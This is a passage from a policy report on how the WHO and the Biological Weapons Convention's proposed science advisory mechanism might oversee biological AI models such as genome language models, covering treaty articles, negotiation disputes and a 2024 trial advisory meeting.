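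WHO member states have also been negotiating an annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement, meant to set the terms for sharing pathogens, their genetic sequences and the resulting benefits. On 10 February 2026, more than two dozen scientific organisations and researchers wrote to member states to complain that negotiators were neglecting biosecurity. IT for Change's *Letter to Member States of the World Health Organization* (2026) argues that AI and synthetic biology are outpacing safeguards such as the lists used to screen DNA orders. It says that as machines for making DNA become cheaper, the risk moves upstream to identifying pathogens and to accessing and analysing sequence data. Third World Network reported that the signatories feared the draft could create new pandemic risks.

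The signatories were campaigning to change a draft, so their letter may be one-sided. Rapid sharing of sequences also helps scientists develop tests and vaccines, so any restriction has a drawback. The negotiations still matter for AI because the agreement is a treaty. Unlike the 2022 framework, an annex with conditions on access to sequences could bind the countries that join it. Such conditions would also affect what developers can train biological AI models on, which they now largely decide for themselves.

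The WHO took a more traditional approach when it updated its laboratory biosecurity guidance in 2024. Risk Academy's *Biosecurity Guide Warns Of Risks From AI, Cyber-attacks And Amateur Experiments* reports that the new edition names AI as a possible threat, along with cyberattacks, genetic engineering and amateur biology. The guidance is meant to help regulators and institutions set rules for handling dangerous pathogens. It therefore treats AI as something that might endanger a laboratory or make its contents easier to misuse, and does not ask anyone to review the development of AI models. The World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states meet, also passed a resolution on laboratory biological risk that year. Such resolutions make recommendations that governments are free to ignore.

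### The WHO's guidance on AI for health

The WHO has published a good deal about AI, but most of it comes from work on health care that is separate from its work on dual-use research. In September 2019 it appointed an expert group on the growing use of AI in health care. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025) identifies three main publications, the first two on ethics (2021) and regulation (2023), and describes their subject as AI in medicine, public health and the management of health systems. A hospital could use them to decide whether to trust a diagnostic model, which is a different problem from assessing whether a genome model could help someone make a virus.

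This separation divides the WHO's expertise. The AI advisory group at WHO/Europe, its European office, includes a computer scientist and a specialist in biomedical informatics, but no job title on the dual-use panel indicates either kind of expertise. Bringing the two subjects together should not be hard administratively, because the WHO's Research for Health department helped lead the expert group on AI and, in 2024, contained the unit responsible for dual-use research.

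The two lines of work came closer in July 2026, when the WHO published *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), on ethics review and oversight. The report argues that AI-based research challenges traditional ways of overseeing research. When the WHO (2026) announced the report in September, it said that the recommendations were for researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policy-makers, and that experts in research ethics, science, digital health and AI had developed them together. The WHO is thus willing to recommend formal review of AI research. It says it wants such research to be responsible and benefit everyone, but its summary of the report does not mention biological misuse.

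The report may still help with dual-use research indirectly, if institutions follow the framework's suggestion and give dual-use questions to their ethics committees. Committees that learn to review AI to protect patients would gain some of the machine-learning knowledge they usually lack. The larger difficulty is that ethics committees mainly see research that involves people, their samples or their records. The bacteriophage team worked with viral genomes and a laboratory bacterium, so an ethics committee would probably never have received the proposal.

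## Does the Biological Weapons Convention already cover AI research, and how have its members discussed it?

The WHO can only advise governments, but the BWC binds the 189 countries that have joined it. The treaty entered into force in 1975, and its ban does not depend on any particular technology, so a country that used an AI model to develop a biological weapon would violate it. However, the treaty does not require its members to review research, whether or not it involves AI.

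### A ban defined by purpose

Under Article I, countries promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also give up weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. This test of purpose, which specialists call the general purpose criterion, allows a vaccine laboratory to keep a small stock of anthrax bacteria but forbids a weapons programme from doing so. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a series of daily reports from the negotiations in Geneva, notes that many analysts think the treaty has kept its wide coverage for five decades because its definitions don't name specific technologies.

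Article I applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and successive Review Conferences have confirmed that this includes artificial ones. A virus designed by a genome language model is therefore a biological agent under the treaty once someone makes it. The treaty covers the bacteriophages that King and colleagues made, but permits them because the work had a peaceful, medical purpose.

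Computer files are harder to classify. A genome sequence in a file is not itself an agent, and neither is a dataset or a trained model. Datasets and models also do not fit easily within Article I's ban on equipment, which covers only equipment designed to use agents for hostile purposes. But Article I also bans developing agents, which normally includes designing them. If a government commissioned the sequence of a more lethal virus for its armed forces, with no protective or other peaceful justification, the design work would arguably break the treaty before anyone ordered any DNA, and so would training a model for the same programme.

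Article I does not list research among the activities it bans, and the treaty does not define where research ends and development begins. AI makes that boundary less clear, because a model that generates candidate genomes can take a scientist from a general question to a specific design in one step. A model such as Evo 2 has many peaceful uses, so building it would not breach Article I even if somebody later misused it.

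### Transfers, national measures and peaceful exchange

Article III forbids countries to transfer banned items to anyone or to help others acquire them. As CBW Events explains, countries must also ensure that relevant transfers are intended only for uses the treaty allows. If a company supplied a model to a customer it knew was seeking a weapon, its government would have a clear reason to intervene. Open release is harder to judge, because the developer has no particular recipient in mind and cannot ask about intended use. The release of Evo 2 could hardly be called assistance to a weapons programme, but a government could reasonably want to know what such a model can do before its developers publish it.

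Article IV is the best legal basis for reviewing AI research. It requires each country to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. According to CBW Events, the treaty applies to everything that happens within a country, including work the government neither owns nor operates. AI companies are therefore not exempt. A government could cite Article IV if it decided that preventing weapons development requires reviewing the most capable biological AI models.

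However, the article lets each country choose its own measures. Another government could decide that a criminal law against biological weapons was enough, and some have not passed even that because their parliaments had other priorities. Such a law deters and punishes people who intend to make a weapon, whereas research review mostly deals with scientists who intend no harm. The bacteriophage team could truthfully have said that it had no hostile purpose, which would have settled the question under Article I, but a reviewer would still have had to ask what other people might do with the models and methods.

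Article X gives governments a reason to be cautious about restricting research. Members promise to help one another, as far as they can, to share equipment, materials and "scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes, and every member has a right to take part. AI models and datasets readily fit that description. If a reviewer blocked a model's release, or a government kept it from users in certain countries, other members could complain that this hampered peaceful science. Such complaints would not always succeed, since the treaty also requires members to prevent misuse, but any proposal to review AI research under the BWC would probably start an argument about access.

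### How members have reviewed science

Article XII requires Review Conferences to take account of new scientific and technological developments relevant to the treaty. This is the closest the treaty comes to requiring anyone to monitor AI. Unlike research reviewers, the delegates consider whole fields of science and do not approve or refuse individual projects.

According to CBW Events, many countries came to believe that a brief look at science every five years was not enough. They had been holding meetings between Review Conferences since 2003, and in December 2017 they agreed on a new series of annual expert meetings for 2018 to 2020. The terms, given in the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019), set aside two days a year for science and technology, "with a particular attention to positive implications", and made genome editing the special topic for 2018.

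AI appeared in the BWC's official papers by 2019 at the latest. Ninety-six delegations attended that summer's meeting on science and technology, and its chair, Yury Nikolaichik of Belarus, wrote a summary of the discussion. Under an agenda item for other developments, countries considered the convergence of AI, cyber technologies and biotechnology, and acknowledged its benefits and the risk of misuse. The summary reports a need for experts to work together more closely, and for tools suited to the area where cybersecurity and biosecurity meet. It also records the view that all countries should share in the benefits and that nobody should restrict the exchange of relevant knowledge and equipment. It contains no request for anyone to review AI research. The summary carried little weight because the meeting noted that delegations had not agreed to it and that it "had no status".

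Two other discussions at the same meeting came closer to research review, although neither was about AI. Countries compared methods for assessing biological risk, from quantitative models to laboratory checklists. Some wanted assessments to address the "intangible aspects of technology", a phrase that could include software. Many supported a voluntary code of conduct for scientists, as long as each country could adapt it and it did not restrict international cooperation.

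Members already disagreed over access to biotechnology in 2019. Mackby (2019), in *Experts Face BWC Tensions, Developments*, reported that developed countries warned about bioterrorism at that year's meetings, while developing countries said they were not getting the full benefits of biotechnology. Venezuela submitted a paper on science and technology for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mainly developing countries. The chair's summary includes the argument that a technology's dual-use potential should not be used as a pretext for limiting scientific exchange.

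Germany, with Chile, the Netherlands and Sweden, proposed a standing forum of scientific advisers in 2019. Some kind of regular science review had broad support, but a few countries questioned whether the treaty needed another body, and the meeting could not agree on a recommendation. The 2022 Review Conference decided to develop a mechanism to "review and assess scientific and technological developments" and advise members, and left its design to the Working Group. According to CBW Events, negotiators kept removing detail during the last week to reach consensus. The decision does not mention AI. It uses "review" to mean following developments across science, though readers could easily think the BWC was about to start reviewing research projects.

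### Risk and access in the Working Group

The Working Group discussed science and technology in August 2023, twice in 2024 and in August 2025. By then, AI was a standard example of why members wanted better advice. CBW Events used AI to illustrate how hard it is to work out what a development means once governments have noticed it, because some of its implications are already apparent and others will probably emerge later.

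In the August 2025 debate, delegations that cared most about security wanted science reviews to help them understand new threats, while those that cared most about development emphasised cooperation and assistance. South Africa spoke for the African Group, and China spoke for itself, Brazil and Pakistan. Neither side criticised the other's priorities. Some delegations argued that promoting responsible innovation would support the right to peaceful use under Article X. This argument is probably the most promising way to make research oversight acceptable to countries that fear losing access.

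Some delegates objected to naming particular technologies in the Working Group's recommendations. They wanted "technology-agnostic" text that would not go out of date, and the treaty's history supports them. Such wording works well for the ban in Article I, which needs no definition of AI because a weapon is illegal however someone designed it. But it may not work for a review, because reviewers have to know which projects to examine. A text that names no specific technologies would leave each government to work this out for itself.

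The chair's 2025 draft included suggestions on governing research through codes of conduct, guidelines and regulations. Delegates worried about duplicating work done elsewhere and said BWC members should not overlook the WHO's guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences. This was sensible advice for laboratory biology but less useful for AI developers, for whom the WHO has no checklist.

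Even voluntary guidance for scientists has caused disputes. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines set out principles that institutions can use to write codes of conduct. The United States advocated endorsing them in 2022, but in December 2025 it rejected a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning any other guidelines. CBW Events reports that by August 2026 the United States wanted to delete the reference altogether. Iran suggested that the group "take note" of the guidelines instead, while China, which had already accepted "acknowledge" in place of "endorse", refused anything weaker.

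Delegations also disagreed in December 2025 about the word "encourage". Western European countries thought it already made clear that an activity was optional, and that adding "voluntary" might weaken it. Russia wanted a clear distinction between obligations and voluntary measures. If a future text encouraged countries to review AI research, some governments would probably insist on stating that the reviews were voluntary.

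At the same session, Iran argued that new biological developments with a significant chemical aspect belong under the Chemical Weapons Convention and so fall outside the BWC. CBW Events objected that if governments applied the same logic to the chemical treaty, work with significant biological and chemical aspects would fall outside both treaties. This matters for AI because researchers use closely related methods to design proteins and small molecules, and a single model may handle both.

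The Working Group's hardest dispute, over controls on technology transfers, is much older than current AI models. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that in August 2026 some states prioritized access to biological materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others defended their sovereign authority to restrict transfers that could contribute to weapons. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge export licence refusals, which they regard as contrary to Article X.

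A review of AI models could easily become part of this dispute. If a government reviewed a model and then withheld it from foreign users, scientists in poorer countries might lose a tool for developing vaccines or protecting crops. The government could reply that it would be unable to recall the model after release. Both arguments are reasonable, and the treaty's articles do not specify how to weigh them.

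### The American proposal for AI verification

In the most prominent statement on AI by a member government, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised many specialists because the BWC has no formal system for verifying that countries keep their promises, and in 2001 the United States had refused to support a draft protocol that would have created one.

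Verification is unusually difficult in biology. Inspectors can compare the amounts of chemical or nuclear material that enter and leave a plant, but quantities of living organisms change as they reproduce and die. Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell which a laboratory is working on. AI might help to search large amounts of public information for signs of a secret weapons programme. Experts disagree about how useful it would be, but according to Fluegel none expects AI to solve the verification problem alone.

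The US government explained very little of its idea. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by someone who has taken part in BWC meetings for 29 years, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on it and that the White House published no plan. According to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the Security Council the day after the speech that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The two positions are compatible, since a country can share an AI tool without accepting global rules on AI, but together they left it unclear who would run a system that everyone could trust.

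Russia called the proposal "brilliant", and SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* records that the United States encouraged other countries at the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, to join the initiative. CBW Events asked whether the system's training data would include classified information that might leak, and whether countries would trust conclusions whose basis nobody could trace. The second problem seems especially serious for a treaty, because a government accused of breaking it would demand to see the evidence.

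American officials described their thinking at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI could help implement, verify and enforce the treaty, starting with the question "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control and international security, suggested that AI could help countries prepare the reports on their biological activities that they submit each year to build confidence. He suggested it could also monitor supply chains, detect attacks early, improve the screening of DNA orders and flag potentially problematic research.

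The Trench reports that DiNanno returned to verification only in the final paragraph of the speech and did not connect it with AI there. The officials also sidestepped questions about how to prepare AI for verification and maintain confidence in the results. The United States submitted no working paper on the proposal to that month's Working Group session. CBW Events' reports on the August 2026 session do not mention the plan, but they record that the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding" in the section on verification. By then, the initiative had produced a list of possible uses but had not published a system design.

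Even if the system had worked, it would have used AI to check whether countries had weapons programmes. It would not have reviewed AI research or given anyone the power to refuse or change a research project. It might have alerted an official to the bacteriophage preprint, but only after the work was finished. DiNanno's suggestion of flagging problematic research comes closest to review, because a funder could use such a tool to decide which proposals need more scrutiny.

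### Two warnings about AI in 2026

Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the Working Group, opened its August 2026 session eleven days after *Science* published the bacteriophage study. According to CBW Events, Meyer cited recent accounts of AI-designed viruses not previously seen in nature, and mentioned opportunities for science and medicine as well as the security challenges. Meyer warned that a gap might open between these capabilities and countries' ability to understand how to govern them and prevent misuse, and told delegates that closing it "is precisely why our work here matters."

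The group had ten working days left, and Meyer, the chair, asked any delegation that disliked a passage to propose alternative wording. Meyer also said the group might need to find ways for the 2027 Review Conference to put some decisions into effect immediately. Otherwise they might have to wait for the next conference in 2032, which would be a very long delay for any measure dealing with AI. Meyer presented the new viruses as a reason to finish the Working Group's report, but is not reported to have called for governments to review AI research.

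UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar appeal on 7 December 2026, in a video message to the Working Group's tenth session. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* quotes him as warning that AI and other innovations are making biology's destructive capability "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before". According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), Guterres said the treaty has no permanent body to assess scientific developments, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no way to verify compliance.

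Guterres urged countries to agree on the report that week and to give the new mechanisms enough people and money. Neither news report mentions a request for review of AI research. The closest thing was his support for a permanent source of scientific assessment, which could help governments decide which AI models to review, if any.

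## What would the proposed BWC science advisory mechanism do about AI?

The report that Guterres urged countries to finish would create the Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism, the BWC's first permanent body of scientific advisers. Governments could ask its experts to study AI, and the experts would report to them every year but have no say over anyone's research project. The mechanism was still a proposal when the Working Group opened its last planned session on 7 December 2026.

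What governments learn about AI at BWC meetings currently depends a good deal on chance. The International Science Council (2025), a global network of scientific organisations, notes that the BWC has relied on ad hoc panels and occasional submissions from national delegations. The programme that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, published for the August 2026 session included a 45-minute early-morning briefing on AI and biological risk. Speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory were to tell delegates what current systems can and cannot do. Such events are useful, but the organisers choose the subject and speakers, and attendance is optional. According to CBW Events, a number of delegations had only one person available for most of that week. An advisory body would at least send every government the same written assessment.

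### A mandate that does not mention AI

The 33-page *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the BWC Working Group's chair, Meyer, submitted on 1 October 2025, does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Annex III, which would set up the mechanism, refers to "scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention", and Annex I, on other measures, refers to "emerging and converging technologies". Delegates have since amended the text many times, most recently in Rev.7, which the BWC's secretariat circulated on 27 August 2026. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript, and its transcripts of three later meetings that week record amendments on procedure, money, trade and verification, but none that adds a reference to AI.

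The mechanism could still study AI, although the text does not mention it. BWC members have discussed AI as a converging technology since at least 2019, and a model able to design virus genomes is clearly relevant to a treaty on biological weapons. The wording also allows the mechanism to study general-purpose models if experts think they could help someone make a weapon. But it does not require any work on AI, so governments could choose other subjects for five years and the mechanism would still have met its obligations.

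Under the October draft, the areas on which the experts may advise include developments that pose significant risks, developments that could help to implement the treaty, education and codes of conduct, and the sharing of new information. The most important area for research review is "developments in national and international governance of science and technology", which would let the experts compare how countries oversee biological AI models and recommend that others review such models before release. The text that creates the mechanism does not name AI, but the mechanism could still monitor AI and might one day encourage review of AI research.

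In August 2026, delegates gave the experts slightly more freedom. The text under discussion had the experts monitoring developments and reporting on them to governments "upon their request". Delegates accepted a South Korean proposal to delete that phrase, according to the United Nations transcript of 19 August, on the understanding that the experts would act "consistent with" their terms of reference. The experts would not need a separate request each time a new AI model appeared, but they would still have to keep to subjects that governments had approved.

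### Who would do the work

The mechanism would have two standing bodies. One, the Science and Technology Review Group, would make a broad first assessment of each assigned topic. Under the October draft, every BWC member could nominate one expert to the group, which would meet for four days a year. If all 189 members sent someone and the group met for the UN's usual six hours a day, each expert would have less than eight minutes a year to speak. The group's main value would be to give every country a part in the process, including those with few AI specialists.

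A Reporting Committee of 25 experts, whom the Review Conference would appoint from governments' nominees, would do the more detailed work. The committee would take the Review Group's assessment, study the same topics and write an annual report with findings and recommendations. It would hold two three-day meetings. In August, delegates agreed that both bodies would meet in person in Geneva and that the committee could also hold informal online meetings as often as necessary. South Korea had resisted deleting the paragraph that allowed online meetings. Because AI changes quickly, these meetings may matter more for it than the six formal days.

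The October draft would draw committee members from research institutions, universities, "biological industry companies" and defence organisations. A machine-learning professor could qualify, but an engineer at a company that builds general-purpose AI models would not obviously fit any of these groups. Members would also need expertise in fields relevant to the treaty, with preference for people who know how the treaty works. These requirements are sensible but favour biologists and arms-control specialists, much as the WHO's choice of advisers did. On 21 August, delegates agreed new wording for three paragraphs on the committee's composition, including a way to replace members who leave early.

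Temporary working groups could fill the gap. The committee could recommend one when a narrow question needed deeper study. Each group could have up to 15 members, who could come from outside the two standing bodies as long as they were citizens of BWC member states. Its chair could also invite specialists from universities and industry, which is the most likely way for AI developers to take part. But under the October text, a group could start only if no government objected in writing and enough money was available, and governments could then object in a similar way to its members.

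The secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, would grow from four people to seven. It is unclear how many of the new staff would work on science. Annex III assigns three new posts to the advisory mechanism, but Annex I appears to assign the same three to all the unit's new duties, including a second mechanism for international cooperation. Either way, the experts would have very little help gathering evidence on AI between meetings.

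### Advice without authority

The draft repeats the 2022 mandate to "review and assess" scientific developments, which still does not include reviewing individual projects. In the preamble to Annex III, the BWC Working Group makes the mechanism purely advisory, with no "decision-making authority" and no say over policy.

The detailed rules contain no procedure for submitting a research proposal, and they give the experts no power to demand a company's data, attach conditions to a grant or stop an experiment. All the advice goes to governments. The experts could have cited the AI-designed bacteriophages as evidence that genome models work, and a temporary working group could have invited King and colleagues to explain their precautions, but neither body could have asked the team to change anything.

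Consensus would further limit what the experts could recommend. The October draft requires it for the Review Group's assessment, the committee's report and the report of any temporary group. If one expert thought that reviewing AI models would unfairly restrict access to technology, the others could not outvote that expert. But each report would have to include "different and any minority views". A government could then read that most of the committee favoured review and a few members opposed it, which would probably be more useful than a compromise vague enough for everyone to sign.

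The experts would deliberate in closed sessions, and observers would generally need written permission to attend. The secretariat "may" post findings online but would not have to. Universities and AI companies would have good reason to read a report on which models are risky, so it would be an easy improvement to publish findings routinely, leaving out details that might help someone cause harm.

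### One AI topic, from theme to report

If governments wanted advice on models that generate virus genomes, the Working Group would first have to adopt its report by 11 December 2026. The annual Meeting of States Parties, due on 14 to 16 December, would then set dates for the 2027 Review Conference. That conference, or an earlier special one if governments asked for it, would decide whether to create the mechanism. Under the October draft, the same conference would also choose broad themes by consensus and appoint the 25 committee members. "AI and the life sciences" might be a theme, with genome models as a specific topic within it.

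If the conference ended in mid-December 2027, governments would have until about mid-February 2028 to name their experts to the Review Group. The October draft calls for the group to meet within 90 days of the conference. But it also allows 60 days for nominations and calls for the list of nominees to be available 45 days before the meeting, for a total of 105 days, so the first meeting would more realistically be around the beginning of April. The Reporting Committee would meet twice later in 2028 and send governments its report by the end of the year, more than three years after the bacteriophage team posted its preprint.

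A temporary working group on genome models would take longer. The committee could not recommend one until its first meeting, and governments would then need time to consider the proposal and the list of members. The group's report might well not arrive until 2029.

On 19 August 2026, delegates agreed that the committee will send its reports to governments each year and that the secretariat will compile them for the next Review Conference. Russia had argued the day before that reports should go to the Review Conference, because Article XII of the treaty assigns the review of science to that conference. Britain replied that saving up five annual reports "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice", and France, Germany, Panama, Singapore and South Korea also wanted yearly reporting. Under Russia's approach, the 2028 findings on AI might not have received formal consideration until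 2032.

Individual governments could act on the report as soon as they received it. A health or science ministry could cite it when proposing that funders review biological AI models. Collective action would be harder, because delegates still disagreed about what the annual Meeting of States Parties may decide. If the meeting could only receive the report, any joint recommendation on AI would probably have to wait for the 2032 Review Conference, which would also decide whether to renew the mechanism.

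### Should AI be the first theme?

The October draft does not specify a first theme, but AI and the life sciences is an obvious candidate. Meyer used AI-designed viruses to explain why the group's work mattered. Expertise in AI is concentrated in a few countries and companies, so governments cannot easily make decisions about it alone. The International Science Council wants advice to reach every BWC member regardless of its scientific resources. A country with no AI laboratory could use the group's report to decide whether its biosafety committees should review computational work.

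The theme might also appeal to governments with different priorities. The United States and Germany held an event in August on using AI to implement the treaty, so interest in AI extends beyond concern about new weapons. Developing countries could ask the experts to cover vaccine design and disease surveillance along with misuse.

One objection is that AI is too broad a subject for a body with ten formal meeting days a year. It could include protein design, chatbots that coach beginners, automated laboratories, DNA screening and the use of AI to verify compliance. A committee that tried to cover them all would probably produce a survey that any well-informed delegate could have written. Other subjects also compete for the committee's attention. At an August event, Panama, Peru and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security discussed mirror biology, the possible creation of organisms built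 from mirror images of life's normal molecules, and suggested the future mechanism as one way to track it. Mirror biology is narrower than AI and fits the proposed committee's expertise better.

One government could also block work on AI for political reasons if choosing the theme required consensus. The United States has said it would reject central control of AI by international bodies. American officials might worry that an advisory report would lead to rules, even though the report itself would not amount to control. Other governments might fear that a study of dangerous models would be used as an excuse to deny them useful ones.

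On balance, AI would be a good first theme if governments also chose a narrow topic within it. They could ask the experts, for example, which features of a biological AI model should lead a government to review it before release. Funders and regulators have no common answer. The question falls within the mechanism's remit on governance, and 25 experts could make real progress on it in a year. They would have to update the answer as models changed, which annual reporting would allow.

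### What the draft asks governments to do themselves

The recommendations closest to research review are in Annex I, separate from the mechanism. Section B, on science and technology, encourages governments to monitor emerging and converging technologies with "continuous vigilance", share what they learn and use horizon scanning to spot possible misuse early. It also recommends that governments consider their national circumstances and relevant international instruments when developing measures "to prohibit and prevent the possible intentional misuse of biology" arising from such technologies. This assumes that governments will adopt measures covering AI but lets them choose which ones.

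Section E, on national implementation, has the stronger language on oversight. It recommends encouraging governments to "strengthen, review, and update" their laws, policies and regulations on the oversight of dual-use materials, technologies and science. "Review" here means that governments re-examine their own rules. A government that followed the advice could still decide that its rules on dual-use research should cover biological AI models, and create a committee with the power to refuse a project.

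This is the closest the October draft comes to research review, though it falls some way short. Section E recommends oversight of research but doesn't mention emerging technologies. Those appear in Section B, which doesn't recommend research oversight. A government could combine the two and require review of AI research, but it could also update its export regulations, place no requirements on AI developers and fairly say that it had followed the recommendation. Section E seems to be meant mainly for laboratories, since its other advice concerns biological risk management standards for "relevant facilities" and high standards of biosafety and biosecurity at private laboratories and research institutions.

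The draft is also less practical than the WHO's 2022 framework, which gives institutions questions to ask before they approve a project. Neither text would require governments to act. The recommendation in Section E would carry some political weight if all BWC members adopted it, because a ministry could cite it when asking parliament for new powers. The recommendation would be more useful for AI if it specified that dual-use technologies include computational tools, but some delegates would probably object to singling out a technology.

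### How close the text is to agreement

The Working Group had tried to finish in December 2025 but could not complete its report and scheduled an extra week for February 2026, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). That session made modest progress and ended with another draft, according to CBW Events (2026). By August, negotiators were working from a colour-coded text, with green for wording agreed in formal meetings, yellow for wording agreed informally and no colour for the rest.

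When the August session closed, 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow. Green text alone had risen only from 90.6 per cent on Tuesday morning to 93.1 per cent on Friday afternoon. These figures measure the amount of text, not its importance, so a disputed two-word phrase hardly affects them. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 20 August, Meyer reminded delegates that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, and predicted that they would reopen green text in December.

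"By consensus" was one such phrase. Russia wanted it in several paragraphs on the mechanism, and Germany asked to keep it in brackets, which mark disputed wording. Meyer had set aside the general question of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting at the start of the week. Earlier in the week, Russia had also refused to approve informally agreed paragraphs on the science mechanism, including one on the Review Group's topics, until other delegations accepted a paragraph on verification. Delegates approved the paragraph on topics by Friday, but the episode showed how a dispute over another issue could delay scientific advice on AI.

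Delegations also disagreed about how to choose the experts. Most that spoke wanted the text to mention gender balance and fair geographical representation, and Niger asked for wording that would ensure fair representation rather than only aim for it. The United States wanted to mention neither gender nor geography. Iran and Russia supported a reference to geography, but preferred "equal opportunities" for men and women to "gender balance". Panama, Spain and Uganda were still defending the standard UN language on the last day, 21 August, according to the UN transcript. Geography matters somewhat in practice for AI, because a committee drawn mainly from the countries that build the leading models might give too little attention to how other countries could use or oversee them.

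Delegates also disagreed about conflicts of interest, which could be a serious problem for a committee studying AI because many people who understand the most advanced models work for their developers, receive funding from them or own shares in them. Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United States were among those who wanted members to declare such interests. The American delegate said that a declaration need not disqualify anyone and would help governments judge the advice. Russia replied that nomination by a government was a sufficient guarantee, and that groundless accusations could be used to block an expert's work. India proposed making declarations voluntary, which Panama opposed. Meyer kept asking what would happen to an expert who lied. Nobody had a complete answer, although Britain suggested that the chair of the relevant body could review the expert's membership.

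Russia is right that accusations can be political, but its alternative would not work well for AI. A government may nominate someone because they work for a national AI company, so the nomination does not show that the expert is impartial. A compulsory declaration with weak penalties would be better than none, because the other members would at least know whose products their colleague had an interest in.

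The science mechanism is also tied to the mechanism for international cooperation, and negotiators have tried to make the two decisions mirror each other. The United States objected to letting donors other than BWC members pay into the cooperation fund. The Netherlands wanted to allow contributions from the European Union and said it was unlikely to contribute otherwise. On technology transfers, China and Iran wanted national export rules to be consistent with Article X in particular, while France and Germany preferred to refer to the treaty as a whole. The United States proposed adding that transfer controls help prevent the spread of biological weapons. Any of these disputes could prevent the whole report from being adopted, although none is about scientific advice.

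Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, told delegates on 21 August that he was optimistic about an agreement in December. He also warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". The final session opened on 7 December with the report unfinished and five working days left.

If the group fails, governments could in theory return to the science mechanism at the 2027 Review Conference. CBW Events doubts that many would commit another four years to a process that might produce nothing, and reports that some individual delegates have begun to talk about using the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons, and scientific advice under it would mainly support investigations of suspected attacks. After an attack, advisers might study whether AI had helped to design the weapon, but they would have less reason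 to advise governments on reviewing AI models beforehand.

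## What have trial runs and the chemical weapons treaty shown about expert advice on AI?

Two efforts suggest what a BWC advisory body might produce if governments asked it about AI. In February 2024, a group of scientists rehearsed the work of such a body, with AI as their topic. In 2025, the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons ran a real expert group on AI. Both groups agreed on an account of the risks and wanted experts to keep following the technology, but neither recommended that anyone review AI research.

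### A rehearsal in Trieste

The InterAcademy Partnership and the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine organised the rehearsal in Trieste, Italy. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024), they invited 38 participants from 32 countries, plus 20 online observers. They copied the two-stage design that BWC members were discussing, an open body followed by a smaller expert group. The open stage had taken place online in November 2023, with the morning agenda repeated in the afternoon so that people around the world could join.

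A real body would find it harder to agree than the Trieste meeting did, because the meeting's organisers handled the most disputed steps themselves. They chose the topic and picked the experts, mainly for their scientific credentials. Under the October 2025 draft, governments would make both choices. The meeting's participants also spoke as individuals, with name tags reminding them that they did not represent their countries, and they did not try to write recommendations. These conditions helped scientists from Iran and the United States serve together as officers of the meeting, but they make the meeting a weak test of whether government nominees could do the same.

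The InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) reports "compelling evidence" that a two-stage body would be feasible and useful, but the organisers were judging their own event. Their claim that the open stage refines a topic for the smaller group looks doubtful, because their record of the Trieste discussions notes that these raised many of the same issues as the online meeting. The organisers had deliberately started with a broad topic, AI and the life sciences, and it seems to have stayed broad. Governments would probably get more out of the two stages if they began with a narrower question.

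The practical lessons are more convincing. The meeting's science adviser drafted the report overnight, and the participants then worked through several versions. The organisers estimated that an established board would need about a month for this, so a BWC body would spend much less time writing than waiting for nominations and meeting dates. The organisers also found that AI required expertise well beyond the life sciences. They could look for it through a network of about 150 science academies, whereas a BWC body would depend largely on the people governments nominated.

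### What the participants concluded about AI

After three briefings, the participants split into two groups. Both groups discussed how AI could help or harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and how it could strengthen or weaken security.

The participants considered large language models and biological design tools highly relevant to the BWC. They were most concerned about protein design, because tools that help make new drugs might also help someone design toxins or prions (infectious proteins). They also noted that AI produces only digital designs, and that turning one into a weapon takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. They cautioned that familiar pathogens might still offer an attacker an easier route, so too much attention to AI could distract governments from more likely threats.

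The discussion of access to technology suggested that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by making information easier to find and share, but could also widen it. The InterAcademy Partnership explains that the hopeful answer considered only access to the tools and left out the money and expertise needed to use them. This distinction would be useful in Geneva, where governments tend to argue only about access.

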